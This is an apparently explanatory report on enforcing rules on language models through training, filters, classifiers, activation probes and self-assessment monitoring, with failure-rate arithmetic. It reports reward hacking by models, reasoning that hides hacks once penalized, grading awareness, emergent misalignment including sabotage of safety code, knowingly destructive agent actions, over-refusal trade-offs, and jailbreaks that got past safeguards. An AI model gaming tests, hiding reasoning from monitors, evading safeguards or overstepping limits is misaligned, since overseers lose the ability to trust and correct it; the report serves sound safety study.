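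A rule's scope can affect compliance more than the number of rules. LIFT-Bench attaches up to 80 rules to separate sections of a document and scores the weighted share of rules that a model obeys. On short documents, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% with the fewest rules and 92% with the most. Claude Fable 5 fell from 92% to 81%, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano fell from 71% to 47%. When rules applied to the whole document, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 66% and Fable 5 averaged 65%, even though these tasks had far fewer rules.

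Vasileva's results suggest why. With each added rule, acceptance rates for rules about structure and order fell about twice as much, as a share of their original level, as those for rules about wording. The drop was largest for rules that require the model to keep track of something throughout the answer, such as never using the same word twice. Rules that need little tracking, such as including a particular word or producing a JSON object, remained comparatively reliable.

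Compliance also falls as conversations get longer. Kutomanov cites a 50-turn test in which compliance fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% for one rule and more than 38% for several rules at once. In another test, repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt restored compliance to 90–100% in many cases.

Where possible, developers should use programs rather than a model judge to measure joint compliance, meaning whether an answer follows every instruction. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) found that, with ten instructions, GPT-4o as a judge passed 65.7% of answers as following all of them, when only 21.3% did. The paper also found that 300 to 500 samples were enough to predict joint compliance from the number of instructions, with an error of about 10% even for new combinations, so an operator with many rules doesn't have to test every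 combination.

### Which rules to train

Because −log Z adds up over independent rules, a developer can see which rules account for most of the draws. Suppose a service has ten rules, eight that the model obeys 95% of the time and two that it obeys 10% of the time. The total is 5 nats, with 4.6 from the two rarely obeyed rules, and a rejection loop needs 151 draws on average. Training the model to obey those two 95% of the time would reduce the average to 1.7 draws, while training it to obey the other eight perfectly would only reduce it to 100.

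Rules that the model nearly always follows can also be worth training if there are enough of them. Raising compliance with a single rule from 99% to 99.9% would take 88 million outputs to break even. With a hundred independent rules, the same improvement in each reduces the average number of draws per accepted output from 2.7 to 1.1. If one training run of the same size, 800,000 samples, could improve them all, it would break even after about 490,000 outputs.

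Training works best for rules that all customers share and that seldom change, because the cost of training is then spread across every output. It also shortens the prompt, which probably makes the remaining instructions easier to follow. If the developer trains these rules together and includes the main task in the reward, the model is less able to satisfy one at the expense of the others.

Rules that vary between customers should be enforced at inference time. With 20 optional rules, customers can choose from more than a million combinations, but the operator needs only 20 tests or guides, plus a check for conflicts. The hardest case is a customer's rule that the shared model rarely follows, because it can account for most of the cost of every combination that includes it. The operator can first try putting that rule in the prompt, then add a guide, and train a separate version only if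 the customer's traffic would repay the cost.

The bank's rule against investment advice would therefore still be enforced at inference time unless many of the provider's other customers wanted the same rule. If they did, the provider could train it into the shared model and give customers who sell investments either a version without the rule or an instruction that switches it off.

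## Measuring the failures that remain

A filter behind the bank's chatbot will miss some investment advice, and how much reaches customers depends on how often the model gives it. The operator therefore has to measure the model and the filter together.

### What gets past a filter

Let e be the model's violation rate, m the filter's miss rate (the share of violating answers it lets through) and f its false-refusal rate (the share of acceptable answers it blocks). Of all the answers the model writes, a share em break the rule and get through, while a share (1 − e)(1 − f) obey it and get through. The residual failure rate, which is the share of delivered answers that break the rule, is therefore

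em / [em + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

For a filter that misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 0.5% of acceptable answers, the results are:

| Model's violation rate | Delivered answers that break the rule | Answers the filter blocks | Blocked answers that were acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8% | 48% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 19% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 1.4% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.6% | 84% |

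The filter multiplies the odds of a violation by m/(1 − f), about a twentieth here, whatever the model's own violation rate. The reductions from training and filtering therefore multiply. If the model violates the rule 1% of the time and the operator can accept only one violation in a million delivered answers, the filter can miss at most about one violation in 10,000.

The formula gives the share of delivered answers that are violations. If the operator resamples until an answer passes, every request ends in a delivered answer, so the formula also gives the share of requests that end in a violation. If the operator instead refuses after one rejection, that share falls to em, or from 4.8% to 2.5% for the model that violates half the time.

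As the model improves, a growing share of the answers the filter blocks are acceptable. Making the filter stricter also blocks more acceptable answers for each additional violation it stops. Suppose a new setting halves the miss rate to 2.5% and doubles the false-refusal rate to 1%. If the model violates the constraint in half its answers, the new setting blocks one more acceptable answer for every five additional violations it stops. If the model violates it once in 1,000 answers, the new setting blocks about 200 more acceptable answers for each additional violation it stops.

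For a rule about weapons, a ratio of 200 to one may still be acceptable. Anthropic accepted a far worse ratio when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When Anthropic redeployed the model, it added a classifier that flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### Which violations to test the filter on

A filter's miss rate is an average over a model's violations, and training changes which violations the model commits. Suppose 90% of the untrained chatbot's violations are blatant, such as naming a fund to buy, and the filter misses 1% of those. The other 10% are subtle, such as describing one savings product a little too warmly, and the filter misses 41% of them. The overall miss rate is 5%.

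Training then lowers the violation rate from 50% to 1%. It removes nearly all the blatant violations but fewer of the subtle ones, so nine in ten of the remaining violations are subtle. The filter misses 37% of this new mixture, so 0.37% of delivered answers break the rule, compared with 0.05% if the miss rate had stayed at 5%.

This kind of shift is likely when the model and the filter learned from similar examples, because cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. It is most severe if the developer trained the model against the filter itself.

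To measure m after training, the developer has to collect answers from the trained model and find the violations with something more reliable than the filter, such as human readers or a stronger model. At a violation rate of 1%, 10,000 answers contain about 100 violations. If the filter misses five of them, the estimate of m is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Prompts written to provoke violations would yield more of them, though perhaps not the kind that customers' ordinary questions produce.

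### How many trials a rare failure takes

Often a test finds no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about −log(0.05)/n, or 3/n. If 1,000 trials produce no failures, we can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Lowering that limit to 0.05% takes about 6,000 trials without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million.

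With the filter, the 1% model has a true failure rate of 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.9995^1000, or 39%, so about three in five such tests would find no failures. A service that delivers a million answers a day at the same rate would produce about 500 violations daily.

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real traffic. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts are weaker evidence than 1,000 answers to different prompts, because failures tend to cluster on a few prompts that the test may not include.

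The person or model judging the answers also makes mistakes. If the judge recognizes only 80% of violations, finding none in n answers limits the violation rate to 3/(0.8n). False alarms are a bigger nuisance. Among 100,000 answers with 50 real violations, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers raises about 1,000 false alarms, which somebody has to read.

Very large searches therefore proceed in stages. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million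 transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged.

The larger search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search rarely misses incidents. The 3/n approximation fails for such a small n, but the exact equation gives an upper limit of 53% for the miss rate. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because fewer than 2% of the transcripts showed any sign of the internet access that made an incident possible.

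### Ordinary use and deliberate attack

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic cannot replace one measured under attack, where people choose requests to make the safeguards fail and can try again when the safeguards hold. If one request in a million is an attack and every attack succeeds, the service has a failure rate of one in a million but no protection against attackers.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, estimates the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the estimate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries on Gemini and 50 on GPT. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so they need fewer tries, but a provider that notices them can close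 their accounts.

Another measure is the cost of a successful attack. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 per model, but failed to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Withstanding a test has the same limitation as a clean run of trials, because the result depends on how much effort the testers put in.

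Plain requests for something harmful fall between ordinary use and determined attack. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results on 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model violated the rules 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%. These are rates per harmful request, so they would be far lower as a share of all traffic. Even if a model made no errors on the 1,849 prompts, its true failure rate on such requests could plausibly be as high as 0.16%.

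In all these figures, a vague hint and a complete set of instructions also count as one failure each, unless the testers grade them by severity. Anthropic observes that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards.

### Classifiers in production

Two papers from Anthropic report how its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons affect ordinary use and how well they withstand attack. The first, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), describes classifiers trained from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model generates example requests and answers for each category, and the classifiers are trained on these synthetic examples. One classifier checks the user's input,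 and the other checks the output as the model generates it. After each token, the output classifier predicts whether the whole answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if its score crosses a threshold.

Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to people who could find a universal jailbreak, one that works on the great majority of harmful questions in a subject. The 405 participants had to get answers to ten questions, and the researchers estimate they spent over 3,000 hours trying. Participants extracted some harmful information, but none got all ten answers in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

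That trial used an early version of the classifiers that refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. In automated tests, the system with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation for each answer and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. These increases were not measured on the system that people spent thousands of hours attacking.

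The automated test allows an estimate of m. The model alone answered 86% of the attempts and the filtered system answered at most 5%, so the classifiers missed at most about 6% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

The second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaces the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one, which makes the final decision.

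The cascade blocks an answer only if both stages flag it, so it misses whatever either stage misses. If the first missed 1% of violations and the second independently missed 5%, the cascade would miss about 6%. If either filter could block an answer alone, the pair would miss only 0.05%, but a false alarm from either one would block a legitimate answer. Developers of a cascade set the first stage to flag generously because a false alarm there only sends the answer to the second stage.

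In the first version of the cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic, and the small classifier accounted for 77% of that. The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute.

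The table compares the four systems. Attackers had eight target questions, and a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each count, assuming vulnerabilities turn up at random.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals in production | Vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
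|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two-classifier cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier and a twenty-ninth as much as the original pair. If the original pair added the 23.7% to inference compute that Sharma and colleagues measured, the final system adds less than 1%.

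The ranking by robustness is much less certain. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the first system, chance would produce so large an improvement only about 4% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are stronger as a group. The evidence that the last and cheapest system is the strongest is thin, because if it were as vulnerable as the first, chance would produce a split at least as favorable to it about 15% of the time. The tests also used different questions, bounties and guarded models.

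Cunningham and colleagues report that in about 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack on the final system got all eight answers with half the detail the unguarded model gives. They also report no such attack on the two-classifier cascade in their bounty program, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025, but in their own tests the older design refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop came from something other than the cascade and the probe. They measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the classifiers scoring queries but not blocking them. Some of the flagged queries may have been real violations, so the false-refusal rate can't be much above 0.05% and may be lower.

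### Reading the model's activations

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only this small calculation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

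Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may open with the same harmless sentence. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe's score toward 50% throughout that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues average the score over 16 tokens at a time and weight each position by the exponential of its score. Positions that look harmless then count for almost nothing, but a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless answer counts heavily, which suits a filter that cuts off an answer at the first flag.

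On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack tests, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of attacks. This nearly matched a classifier built from a separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining two separate classifiers. The probe and the classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, so each could catch some attacks that the other missed.

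In production, the probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a Haiku 4.5 classifier. In the final score, the probe has a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Since the system refuses 0.05% of queries overall, it allows more than 99% of what the probe escalates.

A probe has features of both a trained constraint and a filter. The operator can adjust its threshold or retrain it without changing the model, as with any filter. But its weights work only on the activations of one model. If the developer fine-tunes that model, the activations shift, and the developer needs to retest the probe and probably retrain it. A customer with access only to the model's text cannot build a probe.

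A probe is also less independent of the model than a separate classifier is. The residual failure rate depends on how often the filter fails in the same cases as the model, which is different from how often two filters disagree. A prompt that leads a model to treat a dangerous request as innocent might also alter the activations that the probe reads. The low miss rate on the 7,000 exchanges suggests that this rarely happened there, but the attackers had not been working against that probe.

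### A model that reviews its own conversations

Anthropic has also trained a constraint check into the model. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a system that appends a short instruction after each response, telling Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude records whether the conversation contains a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence explanation. The user sees none of this. Because the conversation is still in the server's cache, the system only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens of output.

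On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger model flagged when given detailed instructions, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate (for more details, see the Chinese news article 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户*, 2026). Self-assessment adds less than 2% to computation. Across four model sizes, at the same false-positive rate, the share of violations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

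According to 凤凰网, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, the full safety rules, had it write assessments, and trained Claude to reproduce them. It then used reinforcement learning to improve the assessments' format and accuracy. This is another case of amortization, in which training imitates a compute-intensive review by a large model. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training data, the model still caught nearly as many of those violations, so it had apparently learned more than a list of forbidden topics.

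The remaining 22% is not m in the residual-failure formula, because the conversations the stronger model flagged can include some that Claude refused, which are not violations. The flagged conversations also leave out anything the stronger model overlooked.

A false-positive rate of 1% would be high for a filter that blocks answers, about twenty times the production classifiers' total refusal rate. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 conversations produce 78 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Self-assessment also performed poorly as a real-time block. 凤凰网 reports that it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, so it missed about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. An attacker who can see which requests get blocked can keep changing them.

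Anthropic therefore runs it in the background. Every night, a program groups the flags by organization, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. Grouping makes a noisy detector much more useful. An account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags. If false flags are independent, only about one in 1,000 accounts with 20 harmless conversations would get three or more. But harmless users who work on a sensitive subject every day would reach three far more often. The assessments let the provider stop an account from getting more answers, but they don't directly reduce the residual failure rate, because the answers they assess have already gone out.

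Zhang and colleagues say that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. In one case that 凤凰网 describes, it helped Anthropic find that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

The main objection to self-assessment is its lack of independence. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small, separate moderation model may understand less of a conversation, but the prompt that persuaded the main model has not also persuaded it. In self-assessment, the same model must recognize that it was misled while the persuasive text is still in its context. 凤凰网 adds that the student model inherits its teacher's blind spots, and that a model capable of deceiving users in its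 answers could also do so in its assessments. O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with controls that no conversation can alter.

Shared blind spots also make it harder to estimate how many violations a monitor misses. Suppose one detector finds 80 violations, another finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first detector found 80% of the second's cases, which suggests that it found 80% of all cases, or 80 out of about 100. Together the detectors found 92, so both missed about eight. But this estimate assumes that the detectors miss cases independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true total is higher, and the two lists alone can't show this.

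### Traffic that never reaches the filter

Testing a filter measures its miss rate, m, only on the text it reads. If a share s of traffic bypasses the filter, the effective miss rate is s + (1 − s)m. A 1% bypass raises a 5% miss rate only slightly, to 5.95%, but it multiplies a 0.1% miss rate by about eleven, to about 1.1%.

During the bounty program for the early classifiers, one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that could release up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Because the classifier had worked, any test of it alone would have counted the case as a success.

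The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap. Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have gained access to the unfiltered model by getting a job with one of its contractors. To find out whether anyone had misused it, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. Claude flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 of them came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

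Here the model's trained refusals were the only layer of defense. The review found no sign of a determined attacker, so it couldn't show how well the refusals would have withstood one.

### Refusals by the model and by the provider

When a closed service refuses a harmful request, either the model's weights or the provider's filter may be responsible. Suppose the model refuses a share r of harmful requests and the filter catches a share d of those the model would answer. The service then refuses a share r + (1 − r)d. A service with r = 95% and d = 60% refuses 98%, and so does one with r = 60% and d = 95%. Without the filters, the first service's model would answer 5% of harmful requests and the second's would answer 40%.

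Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Safety Index on December 1, 2026, with 56 models. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. To stop a model from winning by refusing everything, the score is a weighted average of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on similar harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias.

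Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where the provider's filters can act, and distinguishes API refusals from model refusals. It runs open-weight models on local machines with no safety classifiers. This matches what a motivated wrongdoer would face. But a gap on the index between a closed model and an open one may come from the filter, the training or both, so it doesn't show which developer trained the constraint better. An open-weight model that scores badly might still do well when a company runs it behind a good filter.

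Recording whether the filter or the model refused only partly solves this problem. If an input filter blocks a request, the model never answers, and nobody learns whether it would have refused. The cloud company Ubicloud leaves such requests out of the model's score and reports them separately. That avoids crediting the model for requests the filter blocked, but it means the model is scored only on requests the filter let through. If those are subtler than average, the model will look worse than it is, and models behind stricter filters will face harder tests.

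Running the same requests with the filter on and off separates the filter's effect from the model's own behavior. Sharma and colleagues did this and found a refusal rate of over 95% with the filter on and 14% with it off. Usually only the provider can run this test. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights needs the result with the filter off, because some people will run the model without it.

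## What training changes besides the constraint

A developer who already runs a filter can reuse it for training by rewarding the model for answers that the filter passes. The break-even calculation favors this because the filter already exists and takes little compute to run, but the calculation doesn't include how training affects the filter's value as a check.

### Training against the filter

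The bank's classifier misses one in twenty replies that give investment advice, so even a chatbot that matched g exactly would give advice in about 1.2% of its replies. The same classifier would pass all of these replies if the bank left it running behind the trained model, so its miss rate, m in the residual-failure formula, would rise from 5% to 100%. A different classifier that missed only 5% of them would cut the share of replies that give customers advice to about 0.06%.

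Here the model has only stopped writing what the classifier catches. Training can also produce more of what the classifier misses, if another part of the reward favors it. Suppose the bank also rewards customer satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1, and customers rate replies with advice 0.3 higher than the rest. If λ is 0.1, the ratio of undetected advice to harmless replies in the ideal trained model is e³ ≈ 20 times what it was before training. Advice then appears in about 20% of replies, as it did before training, but the classifier flags none of it.

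None of this applies to an exact test. A JSON parser makes no mistakes, so training against it leaves no undetected violations, and the operator can keep using it as a check. The problem arises with learned classifiers and with programs that test something narrower than the rule. In a coding exercise, for example, the grading software may define a run_tests() function before it runs the model's code, which can then replace that function with one that always reports success.

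Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systemic vulnerability of training on human feedback and related methods. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects recent cases. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one. These tests measured ability, not safety,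 but a model trained with a safety classifier as its reward could find and exploit gaps in the classifier in the same way.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of a coming violation. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

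Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the results do not apply to Gemini 4 Argon itself. Over the run, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

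If those features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention, and that no reader of it could detect, rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking terms would have seen a large improvement even though the behavior got worse. The monitor still had some use, since nearly two-thirds of the hacks showed in the text.

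In a similar Google run where the training signal no longer took the reasoning into account, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first run. One pair of small runs cannot establish how large the effect would be elsewhere, but OpenAI reported the same pattern in 2025 after penalizing a model for writing that it planned to cheat. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

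A model can also learn to recognize when it is being graded. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, awareness of grading increased during training, and the model did not always state it. This awareness was lower in conditions that resembled real use. A high pass rate on a familiar test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior in deployment than it appears.

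### Holding back a second test

The developer can train the model on one test and reserve another to check the result. This works only if the tests fail in different cases. Suppose the bank trains on classifier A and runs classifier B behind the model. If B misses 5% of the advice that A misses, about 0.06% of the trained chatbot's replies give undetected advice. If B misses half of that advice because the bank built both classifiers from the same examples, the figure is 0.6%.

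So the reserved test should use a different kind of evidence from the training signal where possible. If the developer trains the model with a text classifier, a probe on the model's activations or a sample read by people is a better check than a second text classifier. Google's rule applies the same idea to the model's output. Training may score the answer but not the reasoning, so that the monitor can still use the reasoning as evidence.

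A reserved test slowly becomes less reliable with use. If the bank trains ten versions of its chatbot and launches the one that B rates highest, it is running best-of-10 on B's score, which favors versions whose violations B misses. But choosing among ten versions passes at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information from B into the finished model, whereas training on B would pass along a verdict for every sample. The developer can therefore use B occasionally to pick a version. When B finds a problem, the developer can write new examples by hand or clarify the rule, but if the developer adds the answers B flagged to the training data, B will no longer work as a reserved test.

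Holding a test back from training also means losing the improvement its results would have produced in the model. A developer with only one good classifier has to choose between using it for training and using it to check the model. When violations of a rule are dangerous, checking is usually the better use, since training alone seldom reduces violations enough for the developer to drop the filter.

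### Lessons that spread beyond the rule

A model may generalize more broadly from its training examples than the developer intended, whereas a filter's mistakes affect only the outputs it judges.

The best-known demonstration is *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. In a second version of the data, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the broad effect disappeared. The misalignment apparently came mostly from what the code implied about whoever was writing it.

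Flawed tests in training can accidentally teach a model to misbehave more broadly. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model at Anthropic learn to cheat in real coding exercises. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training restored good behavior in chat-like conversations but not in tasks where the model acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated in the exercises, but the other misbehavior largely disappeared.

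Training a model on text about a behavior can change that behavior even when the text doesn't demonstrate it. In a 2025 study, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents that discussed reward hacking without showing how to do it, and the model's rate of reward hacking changed. Most of the change came within the first 64 training steps, or about 59 million tokens. The researchers regard that volume as a limitation, since a developer who adds only a few documents about a rule may not see this effect.

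Training effects that spread beyond the intended constraint can also help. OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse emergent misalignment in a fine-tuned model. Claude's training in self-assessment also carried over to kinds of misuse missing from its training data, whereas a filter limited to listed categories does not extend to others.

The developer has to look for changes in behavior that the rule does not cover. If a bank trains its chatbot not to give investment advice, testing for that advice would not reveal that the chatbot had also become curt with customers who ask about mortgages. A full set of tests on unrelated behavior is therefore part of the work of every training run, including the retraining that follows a new rule or a new base model.

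### Refusing too much

Over-refusal, which means declining acceptable requests, is the most familiar side effect of training a model to refuse harmful ones. It arises because harmful and harmless requests share many features. Suppose a model refuses 50% of requests for help with poisons and 1% of harmless questions about toxicology. Training raises the log-odds of refusing the harmful requests, and the harmless ones, which share some of the same features, move half as far:

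| Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless ones |
|---|---|
| 50% (before training) | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 24% |

Under this assumption, gaining the last 0.9 points of safety lowers usefulness by 15 points. The developer can weaken this link by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training data, paired with full answers, so that the model learns what distinguishes the two.

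Developers seem to have become good at avoiding over-refusal. Anthropic reports very low rates of it for the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, also rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That fits a trade-off between the two errors, although we can't tell from one model whether reducing one increased the other.

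Anthropic found that some of Fable 5's responses to users who discussed suicide and self-harm had become worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation) on its chat service, claude.ai, and planned to address the problem in training for later models. The prompt change worked sooner, but only for people using claude.ai, because companies that build their own products on Fable 5 write their own instructions.

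### A model that knows the reason

A serious argument for training, even where filters are cheaper, is that a filter can recognize only the kinds of violation its designers thought of, or ones close to them. A customer of the bank might ask for a short story in which a wise aunt tells her nephew where to put his savings. A classifier trained on ordinary advice could pass the story yet block a plain explanation of what an index fund is. If the model has learned that the bank avoids advice because customers may act on it and lose money, it can decline to let the aunt name a fund and still explain the term.

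In the constitution that guides Claude's training, published in January 2026, Anthropic keeps a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise prefers judgment, with reasons given, to unexplained rules. One argument for this is that training on a narrow rule can teach a model a broader lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, may learn that protecting itself matters more than the person's needs.

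In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to recall the text of a safety policy and reason about it before answering. The models resisted jailbreaks better and also refused fewer harmless requests.

But a model can understand a rule and still break it. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. An attacker can also argue with a model that uses judgment, but not with a small classifier that looks only for certain laboratory procedures.

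The model may also lack facts it needs to judge well. Whether a question about a virus should get a full answer can depend on who is asking, and a provider that has verified a customer's laboratory knows more about this than the model can infer from a conversation. Training a model on the reasons for a rule seems best suited to varied situations where a single error does limited harm, but it is a poor substitute for a separate check where one error could be catastrophic.

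### One model, several sets of rules

Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, shows why a developer might keep important rules outside the model even if it could do as much training as it wanted. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it put separate classifiers in front of the model for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs). Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

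Defenders need to find the same software flaws as attackers, and gene therapy uses the same skills as designing dangerous viruses. Anthropic therefore planned to lift the biology safeguards for selected researchers while keeping the cybersecurity ones, and to do the reverse for security teams. Switching the two sets of safeguards on and off separately gives four versions of one model. If Anthropic had trained all the rules into the weights, it would have had to train and test a separate model for each group.

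Anthropic used the classifiers alongside training the model to decline dangerous requests, because it believed no single defense is perfect. But it could change the classifiers much faster than the trained behavior. On June 12, the US government restricted the model after Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. By June 30, Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

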